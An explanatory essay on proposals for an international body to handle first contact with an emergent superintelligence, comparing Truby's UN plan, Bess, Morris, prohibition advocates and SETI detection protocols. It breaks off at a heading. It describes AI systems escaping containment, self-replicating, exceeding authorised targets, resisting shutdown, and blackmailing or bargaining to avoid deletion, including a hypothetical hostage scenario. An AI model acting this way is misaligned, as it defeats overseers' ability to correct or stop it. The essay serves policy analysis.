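# Proposals for an Independent International Body to Manage First Contact with Emergent Superintelligence

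## Superintelligence, emergence and first contact

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, though several companies intend to. A few writers have asked what people should do if such a system appears unexpectedly, or escapes the company that made it, and then has to be treated as a party in its own right. One answer is a contact body, an independent international organisation that would prepare for and conduct the first exchange with a superintelligence.

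The worry behind these proposals is decades old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the term to him. In a 1983 essay, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) treats this essay as the true origin of today's warnings about extinction.

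### What superintelligence means, and how close AI is

Definitions of superintelligence differ mostly in how capable a system must be. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, reserve the word for a system that beats large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough gauge, they imagine a machine that reliably does better in one year than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on the same problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) requires less in *Superintelligence and Law*, where the term covers AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps on their own) that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable work.

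The lower bar is more useful for questions of contact, because a system does not have to outdo an entire research field before people need to think about how to answer it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar point in *An Alien Mind*, writing that an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human capabilities, even if it does not surpass them all. Genewein and colleagues add that even their far more demanding kind of superintelligence would not be omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit any machine. These limits matter here because there would be little point in preparing to talk to an omnipotent system.

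No system of late 2026 meets either definition, but current systems' abilities are uneven. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test built from real spreadsheets and reports, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that, in the company's own research, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

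AI models are weaker at judgement than at tasks with answers a computer can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the tests of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Part of the reason is that developers train these systems by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer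 can check the answer and hard when the task is to choose a promising line of research.

### Whether it will arrive, and how suddenly

People who expect superintelligence disagree about how quickly it will arrive. The usual terms are "hard takeoff" for a sudden arrival and "soft takeoff" for a gradual one. Bess (2020) uses both in *Plan B for Strong AI*.

The argument that superintelligence could emerge quickly rests on AI automating AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, effectively enlarging the research workforce. That workforce builds better AI systems, which take over still more of the research. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on the "returns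 to research effort", r, which measures the growth of the automated workforce against the growing difficulty of finding each new advance. Progress fades if r is below 1, holds steady if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

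Those conditions may well not hold. Experiments may need ever more computing power, data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a big training run can take three months or more however good the researchers are. Genewein and colleagues point out that runaway growth in finite natural systems typically flattens into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point AI's growth would begin to flatten.

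The most discussed recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes, human researchers still run the process. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, possibly less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

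Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in OpenAI's and Google's own work than benchmark trends and well-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. The two sides partly rely on different evidence. METR's 1.9 is a change in benchmark scores at one company, and Naam distrusts benchmark scores. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

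Some people doubt whether AI will become superintelligent at all, as well as how fast it might. Kolt thinks it prudent to consider superintelligence but grants that there are compelling reasons to challenge its feasibility. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects could be profound and still no larger than those of the internet. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), who work on automating AI research themselves, were also divided. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that the explosion has already begun, spread across many AI agents and the people who work with them. If so, there may never be a single superintelligence with which to make first contact.

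A contact body matters most if superintelligence arrives suddenly, because nobody would have time to set one up afterwards. A slow arrival would give governments years of warning, and ordinary regulation might do much of what the body would do, though one company's system could still surprise its makers.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

An emergent system is an advanced AI with abilities, goals or independence that its developer did not plan or did not know about. The term covers three quite different situations.

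Unplanned abilities are the most ordinary form of emergence. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times using an enormous amount of computing power, and the results of OpenAI's large training runs sometimes surprise the company. For example, a frontier developer (a company or state laboratory that builds the most capable AI models) might finish such a run and discover in testing that the new model can find security holes in the software that controls power grids, an ability nobody trained it to have. The developer should restrict access, warn the grid operators and tell its regulator. It would not need a negotiator, because the model is still on its servers and does what users ask.

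A developer can also lose control of an AI system, meaning that the system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Chan and colleagues fear that automated research makes this more likely. As people stop doing the research themselves, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems, and a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from what its makers intended) could corrupt the development of its successors or break out of its containment. As an example of a breakout, they cite an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI agents under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

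Suppose an AI agent is told to find cheap computing power, and it copies itself onto rented machines in three countries and keeps looking for more. It doesn't send or answer messages. People have to find the copies, get the hosting companies to shut them down, and fix the security flaw that let the agent out. This is work for security teams and police, similar to hunting down a computer worm.

A system that pursues its own aims and makes demands poses a different problem. Pachocki expects such systems, writing that agents will pursue their own objectives and find ways to work with people "by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them". Suppose a model in a developer's data centre stops work on its successor. It tells the staff that it has hidden copies of itself elsewhere and will resume only if the company promises never to delete it. Someone now has to decide whether to answer, whether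 to believe the claim about the copies, and whom a promise would bind. Switching the machine off may still be right. But if the copies exist, the choice affects people far outside the company, and its engineers have no standing to make it for them.

These situations can overlap, but each can also occur without the others. A system may make demands without ever having escaped, and a runaway agent may be no more capable than a commercially available model. A contact body can communicate only with a system that makes demands or at least responds to messages. In the power-grid case, it would probably help most by not interfering.

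### What first contact is

First contact is the first deliberate exchange between people acting for humanity and a superintelligence acting on its own behalf. The phrase is familiar from stories about extraterrestrials, and Campanella (2024) says that dealing with a second highly intelligent species would be like the arrival of an alien civilisation. The comparison is limited because aliens would presumably start out knowing little about people, whereas developers train AI on vast quantities of human writing.

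Ordinary use of a chatbot does not qualify as first contact, because the user speaks only for himself and the system answers as a company's product. Even if a chatbot claimed to have wishes of its own, the user would have no authority to reply for anyone else.

Safety testing does not qualify either, because the testers set the task and are supposed to control the surroundings. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Such a test measures a tendency and does not involve anyone making or considering an offer.

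When states conduct diplomacy about AI, governments are the parties and the technology is the subject. Chan and colleagues want more of this diplomacy, through shared incident reports, agreements against destabilising uses of AI, and war games. These efforts could all succeed without anyone communicating with an AI system.

The definition has two weaknesses. People may not be able to tell whether a system is a superintelligence, since, as Pachocki writes, it is becoming harder to understand exactly how capable AI is. A body that waited for proof could easily act too late. The definition also leaves the number of parties uncertain. Genewein and colleagues note that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances running in parallel, and that one might also arise from a large collective of separate agents. The body could therefore have to deal with many parties, which might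 disagree with one another.

### Who would be there first

The first people to deal with such a system would probably be employees of a frontier developer. Companies use their newest AI research systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues point out, and outsiders may see little of what happens. METR found that unreleased models were behind the speed-up at Anthropic, and three of them had finished training between July and October 2026. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that policymakers find it hard to judge how fast AI is moving because most research happens inside the frontier labs.

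If one of those models had started making demands, whoever was on shift would have replied first. Neither that person nor the company's chief executive can commit a rival developer or a state to anything.

The other likely candidate is a single government, which might take over the conversation on grounds of national security. It would have more authority than a company, but it would represent only its own citizens, and its rivals would have reason for alarm. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt rivals to strike first. Private talks between one government and a superintelligence would add to that fear, even if they were harmless.

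States and companies have not agreed on who would speak for them all to a superintelligent AI. The legal scholar Jon Truby wants them to settle on a single authorised channel for all communication with it, according to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*.

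## The proposals so far, and the case against preparing for contact

The single channel is part of a larger emergency plan that Truby proposed in a 2026 article for TIME. According to the Centre for International Law, his institute at the National University of Singapore, he wants a UN-backed framework with clear warning signs, preset conditions that trigger the response, measures for shutting the system down, and one authorised channel for both communication and containment.

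The plan applies if technical safeguards have failed and a superintelligence is beyond human oversight. Truby assumes that such a system could reason, persuade, write code and plan better than any team of people, and that it may seek resources, resist shutdown or protect its own objectives. He thinks it could regard people as useful, irrelevant or in the way. He does not predict that it would be hostile, but he thinks nobody can count on its kindness because humanity has never faced a superior intelligence.

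He bases his case on existing law. Under due diligence, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states, and a related duty requires it to prevent harm from crossing its borders. If a company in one country trains a system that later breaks into hospital networks in another, the first country's government should have taken precautions, and it should warn its neighbours and help contain the damage. These duties give governments a reason to prepare together before a crisis. They don't settle who may make an offer to an AI, because states owe them to one another and to people, and the AI has no obligations under them.

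Truby also warns that separate responses by governments and companies would be dangerous. For example, a developer might offer an escaped system more computing power in return for keeping quiet about a security flaw, while the developer's own government cuts the electricity to the data centre and a rival state offers to host the system. The system could then play them off against one another. With a single channel, it would have only one party to deal with, provided that everyone kept to the agreement.

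But combining communication and containment could make the system less willing to trust what it is told, because the people asking it what it wants would be working with the people preparing to switch it off. Police hostage negotiators work under the same arrangement and often succeed, but the hostage-taker knows about the armed officers outside, so he trusts the negotiators less.

Publishing the plan also poses a problem. Truby expects a superintelligence to have absorbed so much human knowledge that it has probably anticipated people's responses, and a published emergency plan would make those responses even easier to anticipate. States would have to announce who the authorised negotiator was so that the system could tell the negotiator from an impostor, but they would have good reason to keep the shutdown measures secret.

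The UN has begun to hear warnings about loss of control of AI, but the United States does not want it to create a new structure to govern the technology. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council ...*, describe a session on 23 September at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked states to agree on common standards for testing and for loss of control, a proposal close to Truby's warning signs and triggers. Britain's foreign secretary promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 next year. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure."

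A contact body would not itself constrain the development of AI, so Kratsios's objection may not apply to the negotiating half of Truby's plan. It probably does apply to the other half, the triggers and shutdown measures, because these would put duties on OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. A framework without the United States would have no access to the laboratories where a superintelligence is most likely to appear.

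### Bess and Morris on living with superintelligence

The historian Michael Bess came to the subject by asking what people should do if international control fails. Judging by its 2018 draft, most of his book is about regulation and shared government that could keep nuclear weapons, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI in check. The chapter on superintelligence comes near the end, in a part called "The muddling path to 2100: makeshift solutions, fingers crossed". Bess thinks people should not build superintelligent machines unless they can show that the machines are stable and obedient. But he sees little in history to suggest that people will hold back, because such machines could give immense power to whoever builds them.

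Bess thinks that what people could do afterwards depends on how the machines arrive. After a sudden takeoff, he writes, people would probably be "completely at the mercy" of the machine, with no way of knowing in advance what it would do. In one of his fictional vignettes, an android called Tóngzhì redesigns itself with its makers' help until it outgrows its body and spreads through the material world. Tóngzhì happens to leave humanity in peace, but Bess stresses that it could as easily have been malicious or benevolent, or have taken as little notice of people as people take of the bacteria in their gut. A negotiator would have nothing to offer Tóngzhì and no way to pressure it.

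In the gradual case the machines stay obedient, and the danger comes from their owners. Bess imagines thousands or even millions of friendly, humanlike robots, with authorised human operators always able to override their goals. A company or state with sole control of such machines could suppress its rivals and even seize their nuclear missiles by hacking their command systems. He compares this position to the American nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, when Bertrand Russell publicly argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union and Truman's government declined to fight one. Bess concludes that everything would depend on the character and ideology of the people in control. Other governments would need diplomacy with those people, because talking to their machines would achieve little.

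A contact body would be most useful with a system that is too independent to obey people but not yet strong enough to ignore them, such as one that depends on a data centre it does not own. Bess's descriptions of the two kinds of takeoff don't include such a system. He comes closest in the last of his chapter's organising questions, about how humans would relate to the new machine-beings if no single power dominated the world. But two of his vignettes about such relations take place long after first contact. One, set in 2114, depicts life under a superintelligent ruler, and the other, set in 2119, depicts cooperative coexistence.

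Bess hopes that people can control a superintelligence, but plans for the possibility that they can't. In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), Andréa Morris, a science journalist and graduate student, argues that this hope is a mistake. She thinks autonomy may be a basic property of every system that thinks, and that such systems resist containment without necessarily being hostile. She gives developers credit for training today's models to be helpful and honest, but warns that this success may hide how the same methods would fail on a far more capable system. In her view, beyond some level of intelligence, people can no longer reliably impose alignment (an AI's agreement with human interests and values) and have to negotiate it.

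Her theory takes its odd name from biology. Humans are heterotrophs, which have to consume other living things, whereas autotrophs such as plants make their own food. Morris thinks that people unwittingly pass on a heterotroph's outlook to AI by training it to see life as a competition in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI freed from this bias would probably discover that cooperation serves it better. It would then become aligned by pursuing its own interests.

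As evidence, she lists properties such as memory, goal-setting and problem-solving, and finds all or most of them in trees, slime moulds, single cells, octopuses, economies and AI. To cover such a wide range, she has to define the properties loosely. She defines learning, for instance, as any measurable decrease in uncertainty about future states based on past ones. A slime mould may well learn in this sense, but that does not show that it can bargain. A contact body needs to know whether a system can understand an offer and will keep its side of a deal, and showing that the system has goals does not establish either.

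The biology is also less reassuring than Morris suggests. An AI doesn't eat, but it runs on electricity and chips, which people want for other purposes. People and AIs can compete hard for these even if neither wants to consume the other. Truby, who expects less goodwill, lists the search for resources among the things a superintelligence may do.

Two of her arguments are useful to a contact body even if her theory is wrong. Developers model AI on neural networks and train it on human writing, so she thinks it is inconsistent to dismiss every humanlike tendency it shows, including self-preservation, as imagined by observers. She also sets consciousness aside and defines intelligence by what a system observably does. A negotiator could do the same. Whether the system has feelings matters a great deal morally, but people could discuss a ceasefire with it without first settling that question.

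Morris writes of diplomacy, but her examples of negotiation include chemical and electrical signals between cells, and she isn't proposing envoys. She calls her theory "neither a technical guide nor operational protocol", and its practical part is mostly work for researchers. She proposes a form of corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction) that ties correction to the AI's existing goals, and an audit to check whether a model wrongly represents itself as a creature that must compete to survive. These tools, which a developer would use long before a crisis, might make first contact go better, but someone would still have to conduct it.

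### Letters, private initiatives and the missing charter

Some writers have addressed future AIs directly instead of proposing an institution. The best-known example is a public message by Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival. It gives any future AI reasons why exterminating humanity would not be in the AI's interest. Because developers train models on public text, such a message could reach a superintelligence before anyone knew the superintelligence existed, and no government has to consent before it is published.

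But anyone else can publish a letter. One writer might promise the system freedom, another might threaten it with deletion, and a third might ask it to overthrow a particular government. The system couldn't tell which of them, if any, represented anyone else. A letter with no institution behind it can still contain a good argument, but nobody would be obliged to keep any promise in it.

Private groups such as the International AI Governance Alliance can draft plans and lobby for them, but they can't commit a state to a bargain with an AI. Nobody appears to have published a full charter for a contact body, with members, voting rules, a budget and instructions for the people who would talk to the AI. Astronomers have gone further by writing rules for the discovery of a signal from extraterrestrials.

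The proposals differ so much in kind that no two of them are really rivals.

| Proposal | Who convenes it | Legal form | Trigger | Powers | Attitude to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truby's emergency plan (Centre for International Law) | The UN, with states and companies taking part | International framework resting partly on existing legal principles | Warning signs and crisis triggers agreed in advance | Shutdown measures and one channel for communication and containment | Wary: it may find people useful, irrelevant or obstructive |
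| Plan B (Bess) | Nobody: a historian's scenarios | Book chapter | Failure to prevent superintelligence | Probably none that would matter after a sudden takeoff | Unpredictable |
| Diplomacy as alignment (Morris) | Researchers and developers, with policymakers | Theoretical framework | A level of intelligence at which control stops working | Negotiation and mutual incentives | A potential partner that values its autonomy |
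| Turchin's message | A private author | Open letter | None: any AI may read it | None | Open to appeals to its own interest |

Only Truby proposes anything like a contact body, and even his plan is for a framework that states could run through an existing UN office. States created the usual models, such as CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency, for other purposes.

### The argument for prohibition

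Many of the people who worry most about superintelligence would not want a contact body. They think nobody can manage a superintelligence once it exists, so all available effort should go into preventing one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot." Miotti's non-profit, ControlAI, campaigns for a worldwide ban. A reader can accept some steps of the argument for prevention without accepting the rest.

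It begins with the claim that superintelligence may come soon. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about it, writes that it would be uncomfortable ruling out an AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if one were still two decades away. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, a safety researcher, sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

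The next claim is that such a system's goals would probably differ from people's. MIRI (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI "using present methods". This leaves open that better methods might work, but everyone building such a system would have to use them. Miotti argues in Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* that even if one brilliant scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without the solution.

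Critics reject both claims. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, calls the machine that escapes and turns on its makers a science fiction trope that a realistic understanding of the technology does not support. It argues that the usual warnings become much more plausible when "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". AI that could design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine against it, and a ban might prevent both.

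If these critics are right, a contact body would be pointless but far less harmful than a mistaken ban. The world would have paid some salaries and held some exercises to prepare for an event that never came, but it would still have the vaccine.

The most important claim for a contact body is that people could do nothing useful once a superintelligence had appeared. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that no human can control and that could overpower governments and their security services. If this is what arrives, a contact body would be in the position of Bess's negotiator, with nothing to offer. Talking could even make matters worse. On Truby's own assumptions, the system would be more persuasive than any human team, so each conversation would give it another chance to talk someone into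 helping it.

But the claim assumes that a system more capable than people would no longer need them, which may not be true. A system can outperform people at almost every cognitive task and still depend on them for electricity, repairs and new chips. A model that ran in one large data centre, with no copies elsewhere, might be better than its makers at mathematics, law and strategy, but a technician could still cut the power. While that remained true, people would control something the system needed. Nobody knows how long that would last, and it could be as little as a few hours.

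A prohibitionist can answer that a clever system would keep quiet until it no longer needed anyone. On this view, the systems that announced themselves early would tend to be careless or relatively weak, and the most dangerous system would never send a message while people could still refuse it. Christiano similarly expects that the companies, through their risk assessments, and the authorities will probably notice nothing until too late. This seriously limits what a contact body could achieve, because it would mainly deal with systems that chose to be found or that somebody caught through luck or good monitoring.

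### Whether a ban could hold

The argument also works only if prevention is possible, because otherwise the effort saved by not preparing for contact would be wasted anyway. On whether it is possible, the prohibitionists have done more detailed work than anyone who writes about contact. Miotti points out that advanced AI depends on a large industrial process with very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Inspectors could track the chips much as they track nuclear weapons materials.

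MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement in November 2025 that turns this idea into rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs by setting thresholds in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Because the parties would not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing safe AI applications.

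A FLOP threshold works only while dangerous systems need enormous training runs. If researchers find more efficient methods, a run below the threshold may be enough, which is presumably why the draft restricts research as well. But research is much harder to monitor than a data centre, because a small group can develop a new method without acquiring equipment that inspectors could track.

A ban has more political momentum than a contact body. Miotti lists a British bill, introduced by Alex Sobel on 8 September 2026 with cross-party support, that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to lead efforts toward an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced legislation with a similar aim. People as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed an open letter in October 2025. But a bill and an announcement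 are still far from a treaty that binds China and the United States, especially since the American government has just told the Security Council that it wants no new global structure.

Other worried researchers would accept a delay. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Its Plan A would slow research, require laboratories to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. He sees preventing superintelligence now and preparing for it later as parts of the same plan. Miotti disagrees and says that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

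Plan A also shows how much has to go right. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of its text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it depends above all on a joint regulatory regime with China. The plan goes year by year to 2040, assuming that America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart it. Alexander offers it as a standard for judging weaker plans, which is a reasonable use for a best case. But its need for almost a decade and a half of good American decisions is also an argument for having a fallback.

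Christiano supports a pause, but he worries that even a sincere attempt could fail because the leading laboratories are not secure enough to sustain it. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, somebody might steal the system or the techniques behind it, and a thief would have no reason to observe the pause. The first people to face a superintelligence might then be a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service with no protocol for contact.

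### Whether preparing would weaken prevention

So prevention may fail, as most people who want a ban would probably admit. Preparing for that failure is compatible with a ban, just as a city can have both a building code and a fire brigade. Bess argued at length for control before he turned to Plan B. Truby's plan includes ways to shut the system down, and a government could adopt it together with the MIRI draft.

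A contact body and a ban on superintelligence are compatible in principle, but creating the body could weaken the case for the ban, even if everyone acts in good faith. A minister who has just funded the body may feel that she has dealt with superintelligence and turn to something else. A developer may tell investors that the world now has a procedure for emergencies, implying that this makes emergencies acceptable. The public may conclude that superintelligence must be inevitable because officials are already planning for contact with it.

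A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose prevention has a 70% chance of success, and its failure means disaster unless a contact body averts it, which it does in one failure out of fifty. The body then adds 2% of 30%, or 0.6 percentage points, to humanity's chances. If its existence weakened political will enough to make prevention fail just one percentage point more often, the world would be worse off for having it. If the body could avert disaster in one failure out of five, it would add 6 points, which would far outweigh the same loss of political will.

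The disagreement about moral hazard therefore depends mostly on what people could do after a superintelligence appeared. Anyone who shares Miotti's picture of uncontrollable swarms should think the body has almost no chance of succeeding and object to even a slight distraction, but much more distraction is tolerable to those who expect the first independent systems to be limited and tied to particular data centres. Nobody has measured the body's chances of success or how much of a distraction it would be.

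Preparation could also strengthen prevention. Both the MIRI draft and a contact body need people who can tell when a training run has produced something dangerous, and a rule requiring developers to report strange behaviour within hours would serve both. A head of government may also favour a ban more strongly after a rehearsal in which she bargains with a system that has copied itself into other countries and discovers how little leverage she has.

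It also depends on what the preparation implies about control. Morris urges researchers to abandon methods that assume people can contain an advanced AI, and she presents a choice between pretending that control is possible and adapting to the limits of control. She leaves out the option of not building the system, which Miotti and MIRI want. A contact body that adopted her outlook would be telling governments that it was already too late to keep control. Truby's framework carries much less of this danger because it keeps shutdown among its aims.

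Contact planning hardly exists, so it has little to do with the present obstacles to a ban. Altman and Amodei warned the Security Council of disaster while their companies went on developing AI, and Kratsios rejected new global controls without mentioning any contact plan. A large, well-known contact body would increase the danger of complacency, particularly if developers paid for it. Its founders could guard against this by refusing developers' money and forbidding any company to cite the body's existence as evidence that a new model is safe to build.

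## The rules astronomers wrote for detecting extraterrestrial intelligence

Since 1989, astronomers have had a written post-detection protocol, a set of rules on what to do after detecting a signal from extraterrestrial intelligence. It comes from the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent society of space experts founded in 1960. The Academy has revised the protocol twice, most recently in June 2026. All the versions deal with intelligence from beyond Earth and do not establish whether the same rules would work for an AI.

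### What a discoverer should do

Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), astronomers who pick up a narrow radio signal that matches no known natural source should first try to rule out natural causes and human interference. Before saying anything in public, they should tell the other organisations that have joined the declaration, which can then check the signal with their own telescopes and help monitor it. They should also inform their national authorities. No party should announce anything until it is clear whether the evidence is credible.

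If the evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence appears credible, the astronomers inform observers around the world, the UN Secretary-General and a list of scientific and technical bodies. The duty to tell the Secretary-General comes from the Outer Space Treaty, in which states promised to report on their space activities as far as practicable. The public should be told promptly, and the discoverers have the privilege of making the first announcement. They then share the data that others need to confirm the discovery, and keep permanent records.

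Nobody should reply, however, until "appropriate international consultations have taken place." The declaration left the procedure for these consultations to a later agreement.

The International Academy of Astronautics' Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI) Committee drafted such a procedure six years later. Under the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), any interested state could join consultations in the UN's committee on outer space, which would aim for consensus. The General Assembly would then consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see the text beforehand. Because an exchange could last many years, the draft also suggested a long-term institution to manage it, which is the closest the Academy has come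 to proposing a contact body.

The UN's space committee received both documents in 2000. There is still no consultation procedure, and the 2026 declaration leaves it to "a separate agreement", as the first declaration did in 1989.

### The revisions of 2010 and 2026

The 2010 version, which the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection* reproduces, is shorter and less strict. It no longer requires discoverers to alert the other parties before an announcement, and it tells them to verify a signal with whoever can help. It also removes the requirement to inform national authorities, which the 2026 text does not restore.

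Michael Garrett, the astrophysicist who chairs the SETI Committee, led the latest revision with the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, the lawyer Leslie Tennen and the science-communication expert Carol Oliver. In *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) explain that the 2010 text focused on radio signals and predated today's social media and AI. Their new version covers any observable evidence of alien technology, such as laser light or waste heat from giant structures. They also ask institutions to protect researchers' safety and careers, and to store the data in at least two places far apart. Discoverers are still not obliged to disclose checks in progress, though they may need to say something to dispel rumours.

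| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes on the rules | Institutions and individuals that join | Signatories | The SETI community as a whole, with no signatories |
| Checking a signal | Tell the other parties first, so that they can confirm it | Work with other investigators, whether or not they have signed | Ideally use several facilities, organisations and methods |
| Replying | Not until consultations have taken place | Not without first seeking the "guidance and consent" of a body such as the UN | Not while the outcome of consultations through the UN and similar bodies is pending |
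| Expert group | A list of volunteers, with a committee to follow a detection | A Post-Detection Task Group | A Post-Detection Sub-Committee |

The drafters argued most about the reply clause. According to Garrett and colleagues, the October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text, and in August 2025 they offered a milder alternative for discussion. The final wording is fairly strict. Read literally, the 2010 clause would allow a signatory to ask the UN for consent and then reply without getting it. The 2026 clause instructs people to wait for the outcome of consultations, but doesn't specify who must start them or when they must end.

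The International Academy of Astronautics has ratified its updated *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). The declaration is dated 1 June, and the Academy announced the ratification four days later (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026). According to the press release, the process "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners". That description is generous, since Garrett and colleagues report that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses. Most respondents liked the draft, but 30 people is a small group to settle how humanity should behave on first contact.

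### Who has to follow the rules

No one is legally bound to follow the rules. The SETI League (2010), which announced that it was the first organisation to sign the 2010 version, noted that the provisions did not bind scientists or their organisations. The 2026 version drops signatures so that the whole field will treat the rules as a shared responsibility. Its advice applies equally to every researcher, including those whose institutions never signed the earlier version, but no institution has promised to follow it.

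Many people who need the advice may never have read it. Garrett told Space.com, in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that the discoverer will probably be an astronomer who notices an anomaly in the data while looking for something else. That astronomer might post about it on social media before anyone else has checked it.

The rules also have a large gap, because they apply to replies and the 2026 text expressly excludes messages sent into space before anyone is detected. People have already sent such messages without significant international consultation, according to *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012), and some would probably be unintelligible to their recipients. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) found no significant restrictions on searching or transmitting, apart from a shortage of government money. Turchin's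 open letter to future AIs falls into a similar gap, since he wrote it before there were any such AIs to consult about.

### Gertz's case for a treaty

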